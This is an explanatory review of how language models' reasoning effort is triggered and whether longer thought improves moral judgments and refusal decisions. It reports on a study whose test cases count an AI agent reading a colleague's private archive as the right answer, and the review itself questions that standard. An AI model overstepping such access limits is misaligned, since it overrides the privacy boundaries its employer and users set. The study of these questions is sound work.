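# Deciding When a Language Model Should Think Longer: Moral Stakes, Novelty and Uncertainty as Triggers

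## How a model's reasoning effort is set, and what a trigger is

A large language model, the kind of system behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, writes its replies in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Many current models can either reply at once or write out intermediate reasoning first. Reasoning effort is the amount of this reasoning, measured in tokens. A question about a capital city needs none and a long proof may need a great deal, so the amount has to be set for each request. A trigger is any signal or rule that sets it.

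Researchers often develop triggers on mathematics, because a program can check the answers. *Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason* (2026), for instance, has a model attempt each problem with and without explicit reasoning and compares which attempts are correct. A program cannot check an answer about whether to break a promise in the same way. It is therefore unclear whether current triggers pick out ethically difficult requests, or whether longer reasoning would improve the answers to them.

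### Reasoning tokens and what they cost

OpenAI tells developers to expect anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens per request, depending on the problem. Developers cannot read these tokens, but they take up room in the context window (the limited span of text a model can work with at once), and OpenAI charges for them as output. OpenAI's *Pricing* page lists GPT-6 Astra, one of its most capable models, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. At that rate, 300 reasoning tokens cost 1.5 cents and 20,000 cost $1. In a sample bill in Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, a guide for developers who use Claude, reasoning took up 312 of 348 output tokens, leaving about 36 for the reply.

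Reasoning also makes the user wait longer. *Shorter Is Not Cheaper* (2026) had three Claude models produce animated explanations in two formats, ordinary web code and a stricter specification language. One of them, Opus, seldom reasoned before writing web code, and the first token of its answer typically arrived after 0.9 seconds. It nearly always reasoned before using the specification language, and the wait rose to 5.3 seconds. For Sonnet, a smaller model, the wait rose from 0.9 to 9.3 seconds.

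Some of this reasoning doesn't change the answer. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) tracked the answer a model would give if forced to stop at each step of its reasoning, and found that about half of all reasoning tokens came after that answer had changed for the last time. Stopping early could save at most that half, since no practical rule can determine with certainty that the answer won't change again. The measure also covers only the final answer, which may be nearly all that matters in mathematics. In a reply to someone in trouble, later reasoning might improve the rest of the reply without changing the recommendation.

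### Who sets the effort

The user or developer can set reasoning effort in advance, usually by choosing a level. OpenAI's scale runs from "none" to "max", though not every model supports every step. Anthropic's developer guide *Effort* lists five levels from "low" to "max"; most Claude models default to "high". Anthropic calls the level "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", and similar-sounding settings produce very different amounts of reasoning. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave 100 moral scenarios to five models, each with a light reasoning setting switched on. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 33 reasoning tokens per call, while Alibaba's Qwen3.5 averaged 2,639. A finding that "thinking" did or did not change a model's moral answers therefore means little without knowing how many reasoning tokens the model used.

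A token budget sets reasoning effort as a number instead of a level. Google lets developers give its Gemini 2.5 Pro model a budget of between 128 and 32,768 thinking tokens, though the model may go over or under it. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a stricter method called budget forcing. If the reasoning runs past the limit, the software inserts the marker that ends it, and the model has to answer. If the reasoning ends too soon, the software suppresses that marker and appends the word "Wait", and the model usually continues. OpenAI warns that when total output is capped, a model can use up its allowance on reasoning and return no visible reply, and the developer still pays.

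A reasoning level or budget that a developer fixes for a whole application is the same for every request, so it cannot by itself select some requests for more reasoning. That requires a setting that varies with the request. In adaptive thinking, the answering model learns in training to decide whether to reason and for how long. Anthropic's current models work this way, and the effort level makes them generally more or less inclined to think. Google's and OpenAI's models also adjust their effort to the request.

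The format of the output can change whether a model reasons. *Shorter Is Not Cheaper* gave models the same 20 animated-explanation tasks in two formats, web code and the specification language, with the effort level at "low" throughout. Opus reasoned in 9 of 60 attempts at web code and in 51 of 60 attempts at the specification language. On tasks about algorithms, the share rose from none to all. The analysis was exploratory, but the shift is far too large to be noise, and the tasks were equally important in both formats. The wording of a message can also have this effect. Anthropic advises developers that adding "Please think hard before responding." makes Claude more likely to reason on that turn.

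A router model makes the decision instead of the answering model. It reads each request and sends it to a faster or slower model or mode. ChatGPT has had a router since 2025. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) distinguishes choosing which model handles a query from choosing how long a given model reasons. A service may do both, with a router sending the request to a model that then decides how long to reason, within a level that a developer chose months earlier.

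These mechanisms respond mostly to how complicated the task is. *From Efficiency to Adaptivity* (2025), a survey, defines adaptive reasoning as allocating effort according to features of the input such as difficulty and uncertainty. Google's advice uses a factual question about DeepMind as an example of an easy task, a comparison of electric and hybrid cars as a medium one, and a competition mathematics problem as a hard one. None of its examples is a moral question. OpenAI comes closer to considering stakes when it recommends "high" effort for high-value tasks, but the developer has to judge the value. The clearest exception is a plan in OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) to switch to a reasoning model when a conversation shows signs of acute distress, because that trigger depends on the person's state rather than the complexity of the question.

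### When a trigger acts

Many triggers act before the answer begins. *Harnessing the Reasoning Economy* (2025) surveys methods that predict a token budget for each query and then steer the model to keep to it. In *Learning When to Think*, Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) trained a small model to open every response with a token that selects no reasoning, short reasoning or long reasoning. Such a trigger takes little compute, but it can only be based on the request. If the request gives no hint of a problem, the trigger has to prompt the model to look for one anyway.

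Other triggers act during the reasoning. *Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) sets two thresholds for stopping. The model stops when it is confident enough, which risks a wrong answer, or when the problem looks unsolvable, which risks giving up too soon. The second rule makes sense for mathematics, where more tokens on a hopeless problem are wasted. Reasoning about a moral dilemma may also fail to converge, but that could be a reason to continue, or to tell the user that the question is hard. A trigger at this stage can use what the reasoning has produced so far, but it works only if the model has already started reasoning.

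The last opportunity to trigger longer thought comes after the model has drafted an answer. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) mentions a method that samples several answers to the same question and uses a fresh estimate of difficulty to avoid unnecessary samples on easy questions. The same approach could send a doubtful draft back for longer thought. A check at this stage can consider what the answer would do, which may not be clear from the request alone. However, the user has to wait for a draft that the model may discard.

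### How to measure a trigger

Suppose an assistant receives nine requests, four of which need longer thought. A trigger gives each request a score between 0 and 1. The four that need longer thought score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the other five score 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The designer then picks a threshold, such as 0.55, and every request that scores above it gets more reasoning effort.

The true positive rate is the share of cases needing the trigger that set it off, here three out of four, or 75%. The false positive rate is the share of cases not needing the trigger that set it off, here one out of five, or 20%. If the designer lowers the threshold to 0.25, the trigger catches all four cases that need it, but the false positive rate rises to 60%.

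Both rates depend on the threshold, so researchers often report a measure that does not. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the trigger gives a higher score to a random case that needs thought than to a random case that does not. The example contains 4 × 5 = 20 such pairs, and the case that needs thought has the higher score in 16 of them, so the AUROC is 0.8. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

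A trigger can miss a request that needed thought, which then gets a hasty answer, or it can raise a false alarm and use extra tokens and time on a request that didn't need them. The survey of test-time intelligence describes the same two errors in a controller with poor estimates, which wastes computation on easy inputs and stops too early on hard ones. Moving the threshold makes one error less common and the other more common. When *Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason* set its threshold at 0.75, the model answered 62 of 500 questions directly and got 83.8% of all 500 right. At 0.70, it answered 155 directly, and accuracy fell to 82.2%.

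A trigger with a respectable AUROC can still raise many false alarms when few requests need longer thought. If the trigger with a 75% true positive rate and a 20% false positive rate receives 10,000 requests, of which 100 need longer thought, it flags 75 of those 100 and 1,980 of the other 9,900. Fewer than one in 25 of the flagged requests then needs longer thought.

### Stakes, difficulty, uncertainty and novelty

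The example left open what "needs longer thought" means. For moral questions there are at least four candidates, and they come apart.

A question's moral stakes are how much people, or other beings that matter morally, could gain or lose depending on the answer. Its moral difficulty is how hard it is to see what ought to be done, regardless of the stakes, so a high-stakes question can still have an obvious answer.

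Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about what is right, not about the facts. A doctor who knows a patient's prognosis but cannot tell whether to continue treatment is morally uncertain. Moral uncertainty also differs from difficulty, because a person or a model can be confident but wrong about a hard case. In Madur's study, the five models agreed on 79 of the 100 scenarios and split on 21. He labelled these groups "model-consensus" and "model-disputed" instead of "easy" and "hard" because the split reflected how the models behaved, and no human had rated the difficulty.

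Moral novelty is the degree to which settled rules and precedents fail to cover a case. It differs from difficulty, since familiar cases can be agonising and some new ones are simple once properly described.

### Five test requests

Five invented requests pull these notions apart, and they serve as a common test for each kind of trigger.

1. The emergency request. A bystander writes that someone has collapsed and stopped breathing, and asks what to do first. A life depends on the reply, and there is no moral puzzle in it. Here the false alarm is the dangerous error, because a wait of even five or ten seconds delays help.

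2. The wedding speech request. Someone has read the speech a friend plans to give at his own wedding, thinks it is bad, and asks whether to tell him. Sensible people disagree about how much candour friendship calls for. If the advice turns out wrong, the likely result is an awkward evening.

3. The feeding tube request. A daughter asks whether to end her father's tube feeding. In one document he refused to be kept alive in this way, and in a later one he asked for every available treatment. If any request deserves long thought, this one does.

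4. The spreadsheet request. A landlord's clerk asks for a formula that sets a column to zero for any tenant more than thirty days behind with the rent. The column holds hardship payments, and only tenants in that position receive them, so the formula in effect ends the payments. The clerk does not mention this and may not have noticed it. As a spreadsheet task it is trivial.

5. The dead father's voice request. A family asks the assistant to speak as their dead father, using his old messages, so that his widow will agree to sell the house. Every word in the request is ordinary. Rules about lying, undue pressure and respect for the dead each bear on it, but none was made with this case in mind.

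| Request | Moral stakes | Moral difficulty | Moral novelty | What the wording reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | High | Low | Low | The stakes, plainly |
| Wedding speech | Low | Contested | Low | An open moral question |
| Feeding tube | High | High | Low: a familiar kind of dilemma | The stakes and the conflict |
| Spreadsheet | High for the tenants | Moderate, once someone notices | Low | Almost nothing |
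| Dead father's voice | High for the widow | High | High | The purpose, in everyday terms |

Moral uncertainty has no column because it depends on which model is answering. A model might be uncertain about the wedding speech but certain about the spreadsheet.

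## When longer thought about a moral question is worth its cost

Reasoning costs tokens, money and time, and it pays only if it makes a good answer more likely. Let S be the cost of a bad answer, p₀ the chance of a good answer without more thought, p₁ the chance with more thought, and c the cost of the thinking. A model that answers at once faces an expected loss of S × (1 − p₀). A model that thinks first faces S × (1 − p₁) + c. Longer thought is therefore worth its cost when

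S × (p₁ − p₀) > c

Here is the rule applied to three of the test requests, with invented numbers and c set at 0.5 throughout.

| Request | S | p₁ − p₀ | S × (p₁ − p₀) | Worth thinking longer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 100 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Wedding speech | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | No |
| Feeding tube | 100 | 0.02 | 2 | Yes |

The emergency and feeding tube requests have the same stakes, but longer thought is worthwhile only for the feeding tube request. Standard first-aid advice is as good after one second as after ten, and a realistic c would be well above 0.5 because someone who has stopped breathing can't wait. A trigger based on stakes alone would delay that reply, while one based on difficulty alone would pick out the wedding speech, where little is at stake. Longer thought also doesn't help with some hard questions. If the chance of a good answer is 0.4 with or without it, the gain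 is zero however high the stakes are.

A model can apply the same rule to each further stretch of reasoning, continuing as long as the next stretch is worth its cost. The wedding speech might then justify a brief reflection at a cost of 0.1. But deciding step by step can make a model stop too early. The first few hundred tokens on the feeding tube request might only restate the conflict between the father's two documents. A model that stopped there because nothing had improved would never consider whether he understood the later document when he signed it.

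For high-stakes requests, even a small improvement in the answer can justify the price of longer reasoning. At the listed price of GPT-6 Astra, 20,000 reasoning tokens cost $1, so if a bad answer would do more than $1,000 of harm, reducing its probability by one in a thousand is worth the price. But the people who pay for the reasoning are often not the people a bad answer would harm. In the spreadsheet request, the developer would pay for the tokens, while the tenants would lose the hardship payments if the answer were bad. A developer that counts only its own costs and those of its customers will set S too low.

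### Metareasoning and deferral

Computer scientists call this kind of decision rational metareasoning, or reasoning about how much to reason. Eric Horvitz wrote about action under limited computing resources in 1987, and psychologists later applied similar ideas to human memory and decision-making under the name "resource rationality". The general version compares the expected gain in the answer's value from more computation with the cost of that computation, rather than sorting answers into good and bad.

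An exact calculation would defeat its own purpose, because the surest way to find out what more thinking would achieve is to do it. Practical triggers therefore rely on substitutes that take little compute. A stakes detector estimates S, and a measure of the model's uncertainty estimates, at best, 1 − p₀, the chance that the quick answer is bad. Neither estimates how much the answer would improve with more thinking.

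Deferral rules lead to the same threshold. A deferral rule determines when a program hands a case to a slower and better judge, as when a program that reads medical scans passes the doubtful ones to a doctor. One of the two possible errors usually does more harm than the other. In the feeding tube example, if the model skips thinking that would have corrected a bad answer, it loses 99.5 (the 100 at stake, less the 0.5 it saved). If it thinks needlessly, it loses 0.5. If q is the chance that more thought would turn a bad answer into a good one, thinking is better when q × 99.5 exceeds (1 − q) × 0.5, which happens once q passes 0.005, or c divided by S. For the wedding speech, where S is 1, the two errors lose the same amount, so q has to pass 0.5.

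Whether a high false alarm rate is acceptable depends on these costs. Out of 10,000 requests, the earlier trigger flagged 75 of the 100 that needed longer thought and 1,980 that did not. Suppose that longer thought would correct all 100 answers and that each bad answer costs 100. The trigger then prevents losses of 7,500 at a thinking cost of about 1,030, a net gain of roughly 6,470. Thinking longer about every request would prevent losses of 10,000 at a cost of 5,000, a net gain of only 5,000. If a bad answer costs 1,000 instead, the trigger gains about 74,000 and thinking longer about everything gains 95,000, because the losses from the 25 cases the trigger misses now exceed what it saves on thinking. When the stakes are high enough, always thinking longer is better than using even a fairly good trigger, provided that the delay does no harm.

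### From cached rules to real bargaining

A model that decides to think longer still has to choose how to think. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose a range of methods that require different amounts of resources. They start from contractualism, the view that people with different values should act on terms that all of them would accept under fair conditions. Ideally, everyone affected would negotiate with full information and unlimited time. Since this is seldom possible, Levine and colleagues use methods that require fewer resources to approximate that negotiation.

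The method that takes the least work is applying a cached rule, such as "don't read a colleague's private files", which stores the result of earlier agreements. A system can also store weights for each person's welfare and use them to add up gains and losses. Universalisation takes more work, because the system has to imagine what would happen if everyone felt free to act in the same way. Virtual bargaining takes still more, because the system simulates a negotiation among the particular people affected. The method that takes the most work is bargaining between real people, as in a legislature or a citizens' assembly. In the dead father's voice request, the system could try a modest version of this by suggesting that the family talk openly to the widow.

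Levine and colleagues call the choice among these methods the mechanism-selection problem. In their formalisation, an agent picks the mechanism m with the highest value of

E[Δu₁ × Δu₂ × … × Δu_N − C(m)]

E is the expected value. Each Δu is one affected person's gain, compared with no cooperation, from the arrangement that mechanism m produces. C(m) is the cost of using the mechanism, including computation and the effort of getting information from people. Multiplying the gains favours arrangements that benefit everyone. If two people can divide ten units of benefit, an even split scores 5 × 5 = 25, a nine-to-one split scores 9 × 1 = 9, and a split that leaves one person with nothing scores 0.

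Suppose a cached rule would score 20 at a cost of 0.1, while virtual bargaining would score 23 at a cost of 2. After subtracting costs, bargaining is better, by 21 to 19.9. If bargaining would score only 21, the rule is better. As in S × (p₁ − p₀) > c, extra effort has to improve the result by more than it costs. The formula, which Levine and colleagues present as one option among several, is sensitive to the choice of unit. Halving the unit doubles every number, which multiplies the product of the gains by 4 for two people and by 1,024 for ten, while the cost only doubles. An arbitrary choice of unit could therefore decide whether the agent follows a rule or simulates a bargain.

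They also ran an experiment with DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. They developed their prompts on 130 cases, then tested the models on 240 cases about AI agents at work, half easy and half hard. In the hard cases, everyone benefits if the agent breaks a common rule. In one, an AI project assistant needs a work email from the private archive of Chloe, a colleague nobody can reach. Without it, the team, including Chloe, could miss out on a $1.2 million bonus pool and two years of secure work. In the easy cases, breaking the rule does serious harm for a small benefit to one person, so the rule and the simulated bargain lead to the same answer.

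The first of four prompts asked for only a yes or no, the second told the model to apply the most obvious rule, and the third told it to simulate a negotiation. The fourth told it to choose between the rule and the negotiation according to how unusual the case was and how much was at stake. On the easy cases, accuracy was almost perfect with every prompt. On the hard cases, applying a rule used few tokens but often gave the wrong answer by the authors' standard, while simulating a negotiation was nearly always right but used the most tokens. Letting the model choose gave results in between, and seemed to help o4-mini most. In the case of Chloe's email, DeepSeek R1 refused access when it answered at once or applied a rule, but approved it when it simulated a negotiation or chose its own method.

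This shows that models can vary their effort on instruction, but it is weaker evidence that the extra effort produces better moral answers. Levine and colleagues wrote the answer key from the contractualist ideal, and their bargaining prompt told the model to treat the outcome of the bargain as the moral answer, so the prompt and the key shared a standard. The right answer in every hard case was to break the rule, so a prompt could raise the hard-case score just by making a model more permissive. An employer might reasonably want an AI agent to stay out of private archives even if an imagined negotiation would allow it in. Gemini 2.5 Flash also helped write the agent cases it was later tested on. Levine and colleagues say that the causal link between token use and accuracy needs more work.

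The prompt that let models choose tells them to apply a rule if the case is standard or the stakes are low, and to simulate a bargain only if the case is unusual and the stakes are at least moderate. This trigger handles three of the test requests well. The emergency is standard, the wedding speech has low stakes, and the dead father's voice is both unusual and serious enough for a bargain. The feeding tube request is riskier because hospitals often see such conflicts, so a model could class it as standard and apply a rule such as "follow the most recent document". The spreadsheet request looks like routine work, so a model would not consider the tenants.

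The proposal for AI builds on a theory of human moral judgment that Levine, Chater and colleagues set out in *Resource-rational contractualism*, which drew 27 published commentaries in June 2026. Lloyd, in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism*, argues that many ordinary moral judgments, including those about animals and people not yet born, are hard to explain as agreements. The dead father raises a similar problem, since he can't bargain and has no obvious way to gain from a bargain. *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026) disputes that computational capacity alone determines which method people use, and points to the lasting influence of habitual responses. Levine, Chater and colleagues revised the theory in response to the commentaries in *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism* (2026).

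### Do people think harder when more is at stake?

If people follow something like the cost-benefit rule, they should rely on simple rules when little is at stake and think harder when a mistake would be serious. Wu, Ren and colleagues tested this in *Resource-rational moral judgment* (2024) with 200 people, 50 in each of four conditions. Half read about an urgent-care doctor with ten patients in a queue. The patients' symptoms ranged from low to medium severity in the low-stakes version and from medium to high in the high-stakes version. The first patient in the queue was never the sickest, and the gap in severity between the two was the same in both versions.

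On an acceptability scale from 1 to 7, people rated treating the first patient first at 5.6 when the stakes were low and 4.0 when they were high. Their rating for treating someone else first rose from 4.2 to 5.4.

The other participants read about a stranger who offers Hank money to paint ten neighbours' front doors blue. Raising the offer from $50,000 to $5 million lowered the rating for refusing from 6.4 to 5.9 and raised the rating for accepting from 4.4 to 5.3. At the higher sum, a distinct group of participants thought Hank should give his neighbours half the money, a split people might agree to if they bargained.

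The results fit the theory, but Wu and colleagues measured judgments and didn't record whether people in the high-stakes conditions thought any longer. Threshold deontology, the view that rules hold until breaking them would prevent something bad enough, predicts the same shift without any extra thinking. Wu and colleagues suggest limiting or extending people's thinking time as a further test, which would help separate the two explanations.

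They gave the same questions to three models from 2023, 50 times each. In the queue scenario, GPT-4's ratings shifted in the same direction as people's, from 7.0 to 6.5 for following the queue and from 3.4 to 4.8 for breaking it. But when asked whom the doctor should treat first, it chose the first patient every time. Mixtral 8x7B's ratings changed with the stakes only on the question of whether Hank could accept the money. GPT-3.5 often failed the comprehension questions or gave no rating. These results are dated, and nobody appears to have published a replication with current models.

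The closest later studies changed other features of the cases. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) examined the reasons models gave in trolley dilemmas, where a vehicle will kill one of two groups of people. More capable models leaned towards rules and duties when the groups were the same size, and towards consequences when one group was larger. These models were responding to the difference between the options, which Wu and colleagues had deliberately held constant in the queue scenario.

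Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, tested 12 models on choices between two patients who need the same scarce treatment, such as a kidney transplant, when one has a habit, such as heavy drinking, that may have contributed to the illness. Models and people gave almost identical average ratings of how responsible patients are for such habits (4.43 and 4.42 out of 5). But most people gave the kidney to the patient without the habit, while the models overwhelmingly preferred to choose at random. The researchers also ran seven of the models with thinking both on and off. Thinking brought most model families closer to people's views about responsibility but, if anything, moved their allocation decisions further from people's.

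### Unfamiliar problems and trained intuition

A well-known argument in moral psychology implies that novelty, more than stakes, should prompt longer thought. Joshua Greene, a psychologist and philosopher at Harvard, compares the moral mind to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. In *Moral Tribes* (2013) and related work, he argues that automatic responses are only as good as the experience behind them. Evolution, culture and personal trial and error can produce good instincts about familiar matters, such as whether to help a friend or hit a stranger, but those instincts would suit a new kind of problem only by luck. People should therefore use controlled reasoning, the manual mode, when a moral problem is unfamiliar.

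In terms of the cost-benefit rule, the argument gives a reason to expect a low p₀ in unfamiliar cases, but it doesn't show that p₁ is much higher. Controlled reasoning also depends on premises, which people and models take mostly from familiar cases. A model that reasons about the dead father's voice will probably compare it with forging a letter or an actor playing a part. If the comparison is poor, a longer chain of reasoning will draw more conclusions from the same mistake.

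Greene ties controlled reasoning to judgments that favour the greater good, and automatic emotional responses to judgments that follow moral rules. The evidence is mixed. Wu and colleagues note that some experiments found that people made fewer judgments based on consequences when under time pressure or mental load, while others found no effect or the reverse. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports that Nyx Ng, Dillon Luke and Bertram Gawronski asked people to think about their reasons or to rely on their intuitions while judging 48 dilemmas. In three experiments, with 165, 249 and 503 participants, thinking about reasons made people more sensitive to moral norms. It made them more sensitive to consequences in only one experiment.

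The time people took did not explain the effect on norms. In the largest experiment, people who reflected on their intuitions instead of their reasons showed no similar increase. What people thought about seems to have mattered more than how long they thought. If the same holds for language models, a trigger that only adds tokens could do less than an instruction about what to consider.

The philosopher Peter Railton questions the low opinion of intuition, arguing that intuitions can come from a flexible learning system that builds up a rich picture of social situations. An experienced driver similarly senses trouble before being able to say what is wrong. Such a system can handle new cases that are similar enough in structure to old ones. A nurse who has sat with many grieving families might see at once what is wrong with speaking to the widow in her husband's voice, even if she has never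 heard of software that can do it. A language model's immediate answer also draws on learning from far more text than anyone could read, so its p₀ may be high in some cases that look new, leaving less for further thought to add. It is much less clear whether training on text gives a model anything like the nurse's feel for such situations.

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt doubts the reasoning instead. In "The emotional dog and its rational tail" (2001), he argues that people usually reach moral judgments by intuition and then reason to justify them, as a lawyer defends a client. If so, longer thought would produce a more persuasive defence of the same answer. In the rule, p₁ would equal p₀ and the extra thinking would be wasted, or even harmful if it left the user more confident in bad advice. The finding that about half of a model's reasoning tokens come after its last change of answer is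 consistent with this, though it doesn't show that the later tokens are rationalisation. Haidt accepts that other people's arguments can change someone's mind. A model that seriously works through the widow's likely objections might get some of that benefit on its own.

Railton's and Haidt's objections both imply that longer thought is less valuable. If Railton is right, a model can often trust its quick answer, but on Haidt's view that answer may still be bad, and the remedy is a different kind of thinking or a second opinion. Greene's argument still has some force against both when little in past experience resembles the problem, assuming that someone can identify those cases, which requires measuring novelty.

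### What counts as a good answer

The rule depends on p₀ and p₁, and both depend on what counts as a good answer. When people broadly agree on the right outcome, as in the emergency request, a checker can compare the reply with it. When reasonable people disagree, someone has to choose the standard, and that choice can determine whether thinking appears to help.

In the kidney cases, whether longer thought helped depends on the standard used to judge the answers. If the human majority sets the standard, thinking failed to improve the models' allocations and may have made them worse. A doctor who believes that hospitals should never penalise patients for past conduct would see the models' shift towards random choice as an improvement. Other studies use other standards. Levine and colleagues score answers against an ideal bargain. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) compares a model's actions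 with its own moral judgment and reports that reasoning about the stakes brought the two closer together. This greater consistency helps only if the model's judgment was sound.

A process standard covers how an answer handles the question. For the feeding tube request, a good reply would ask what changed between the father's two documents, whether he understood the later one, and who has the legal authority to decide. It would also tell the daughter that thoughtful people disagree about such cases, but still help her. Two replies could lean toward different decisions and both meet this standard.

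The choice of standard also affects the wedding speech case. If there is a single right answer about whether to tell the friend, a quick reply might be right half the time, so longer thought could help a lot. If any considerate and honest suggestion counts as good, a quick reply is probably good already, and the gain of 0.3 in the worked example shrinks towards zero. Disagreement among people about a question therefore doesn't show that a model's first answer needs improving.

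Under a process standard, a grader who counts considerations will favour longer reasoning even when the advice is no better, because longer reasoning tends to turn up more of them. A reply could also weigh every relevant point about the dead father's voice and still write the deceptive message. Graders using an outcome standard would reject that reply if they had first agreed that deceiving the widow is unacceptable. A fair test of longer thinking could use both standards. Graders would first rule out outcomes that almost nobody would defend, then judge how well the remaining answers deal with the question. The replies would be of similar length so that graders don't reward the longer ones for length alone.

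## Whether longer thinking improves moral and safety decisions

Under the cost rule, longer thinking is worthwhile only if p₁ is higher than p₀. Researchers can test whether it is higher by giving a model the same question with reasoning turned off and on.

### Moral verdicts with and without reasoning

Madur ran the most direct test of this kind on moral questions. His 100 scenarios included 15 trolley problems, 25 cases about values such as fairness and loyalty, and 10 current dilemmas such as autonomous weapons. Another 20 scenarios were 10 cases worded two ways, and the last 30 were 10 cases in three versions with different people. The five models answered every scenario three times in each mode. Each answer included a yes-or-no verdict and the ethical framework the model reported using, such as utilitarianism (judging acts by their consequences) or deontology (judging them by duties).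 Madur then compared the majority answers in the two modes.

| Model | Mean reasoning tokens | Verdict changed | Stated framework changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5 | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

The two models that reasoned most also changed their verdicts most, but Gemini used six times as many tokens as GPT-5.5 and changed its verdicts far less. The table compares five different models without controlling how much each one reasoned, so it can't show whether more reasoning causes more change. Gemini's "off" setting also allowed a little reasoning.

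Madur concludes that reasoning changes how a model labels its justification more often than it changes the verdict. Some of that relabelling is probably noise, because the stated framework varied among the three answers a model gave in the same mode on 4 to 22 of the 100 scenarios, depending on the model and mode, while the verdict varied on at most 7. The models also chose among six frameworks but only two verdicts, which left more room for the framework to change.

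Across all 100 scenarios, the five models agreed with each other about equally with reasoning on or off. But in the 21 scenarios that had split them when they answered immediately, the average number of agreeing pairs rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of ten with reasoning on. A four-to-one split leaves six pairs in agreement, and a three-to-two split leaves four. Agreement increased in ten of these 21 scenarios, fell in four and stayed the same in seven.

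This result is statistically significant on its own (p = 0.026), but not after correcting for the roughly 20 comparisons Madur made. He also picked the 21 scenarios because the models disagreed on them with reasoning off. If some of that disagreement was due to chance, it would shrink on a second measurement whether or not the models reasoned. Chance would also cause a few of the 79 unanimous scenarios to split, and four did. Verdicts seldom varied between repeated answers, so this effect may be small, but the rise in agreement is small too. Asking the models again with reasoning still off would show how much of the rise is due to chance.

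Even a solid rise in agreement would not show better judgment. Suppose that, after thinking, all five models give the daughter in the feeding tube request the same advice, to follow her father's most recent document. If he didn't understand what he was signing, they are all wrong. Models learn from much the same text, so they can make the same mistakes. On a contested question such as the wedding speech, greater agreement might also mean that a reasonable view no longer appears in the answers. Madur's scenarios have no correct answers attached, and no panel of ethicists checked them, so his data can't distinguish these possibilities from real improvement.

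The cases that vary the people involved come closer to testing the quality of the verdicts. When details such as race or nationality changed, DeepSeek gave inconsistent verdicts on three of the ten cases with reasoning off and on one with reasoning on. GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5 each went from two to one, and Claude and Gemini stayed at one. Almost everyone would agree that a verdict is better if it doesn't depend on someone's race, but some of the details Madur varied, such as age and criminal record, can be morally relevant. The drop was also only one or two cases in each model that changed.

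Other studies have found it hard to control how much a model reasons. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), several low-effort settings produced no reasoning at all on most moral questions, and a budget of 8,000 tokens could yield a median of fewer than ten reasoning tokens. *HireWatch* (2026), a test of compliance with US employment law, could not isolate the effect of thinking in Claude Sonnet 4.6, because switching thinking on also meant raising the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are.

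### Refusing harmful requests

Safety tests have clearer correct answers, since a model should refuse harmful requests and help with harmless ones. Longer thinking ought to help it tell them apart. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) examined this in four open-weight models: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. The study used 2,500 harmful and 2,885 harmless requests, with more harmless ones added for some analyses. Four safety classifiers labeled whether each final reply was a refusal.

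They began with an activation probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input instead of its text. The probe predicted whether each model would eventually refuse from its state at the first token of its reasoning, with an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.95. The first word alone was a far weaker predictor. Most of the signal appeared as the model finished reading the request, before it wrote anything.

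An early decision can be a good one, since some requests are obviously harmful. Ri and colleagues therefore examined what the rest of the reasoning contributed. They cut it off after 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of its length and sampled eight replies from each point. They measured disagreement as 4q(1 − q), where q is the share of refusals. This is 1 for an even split, 0.19 when 95% of replies go the same way, and 0 when they all match. The average was already below 0.2 after the first fifth of the reasoning.

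That measure only compares replies that share the same opening, so Ri and colleagues also ran each request 32 times with reasoning off and 32 times with it on. The majority outcome stayed the same for 70% to 97% of requests, depending on the model and the type of request. Where it changed, reasoning acted much like a shift in the threshold for refusing. Three models became more willing to comply with both harmful and harmless requests, while GPT-OSS became more likely to refuse both. The models therefore tended to improve on one type of request and get worse on the other, and none improved on both.

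These models were small and medium-sized, and Ri and colleagues deliberately chose difficult harmful requests. They also cite work on other reasoning tasks, where researchers could often use probes to predict the final answer early on easy questions, but much less well on hard ones. Deciding whether to refuse may be more like answering an easy question, even when the request is tricky.

Refusal is only a partial stand-in for moral judgment, because neither refusing nor agreeing to help settles most of the test requests. Refusing the daughter's question about the feeding tube would abandon her, while agreeing to help leaves open what to tell her. The spreadsheet request would pass any check for harmful wording. The two decisions may also work differently inside a model. *Principled Under Pressure* cites earlier work by the same author on Olmo-3, which found that refusal draws on a narrow part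 of the model's representation of moral matters, the part concerned with harm, while moral judgments draw on much more of it. A model could therefore decide whether to refuse at the first token and still need to work out part of a moral question.

### Do reasoning traces decide or rationalise?

A reasoning trace is the text a model writes before its answer. If the outcome is mostly fixed before the trace begins, the trace may justify that outcome after the fact, as Haidt argues people's moral reasoning often does for their intuitions. Ri and colleagues looked for signs of real deliberation in traces for 500 requests. Three other models labelled each sentence as leaning towards refusal, towards compliance or neither. Whenever a trace switched sides, the researchers cut it before and after the switch and sampled 100 replies from each point.

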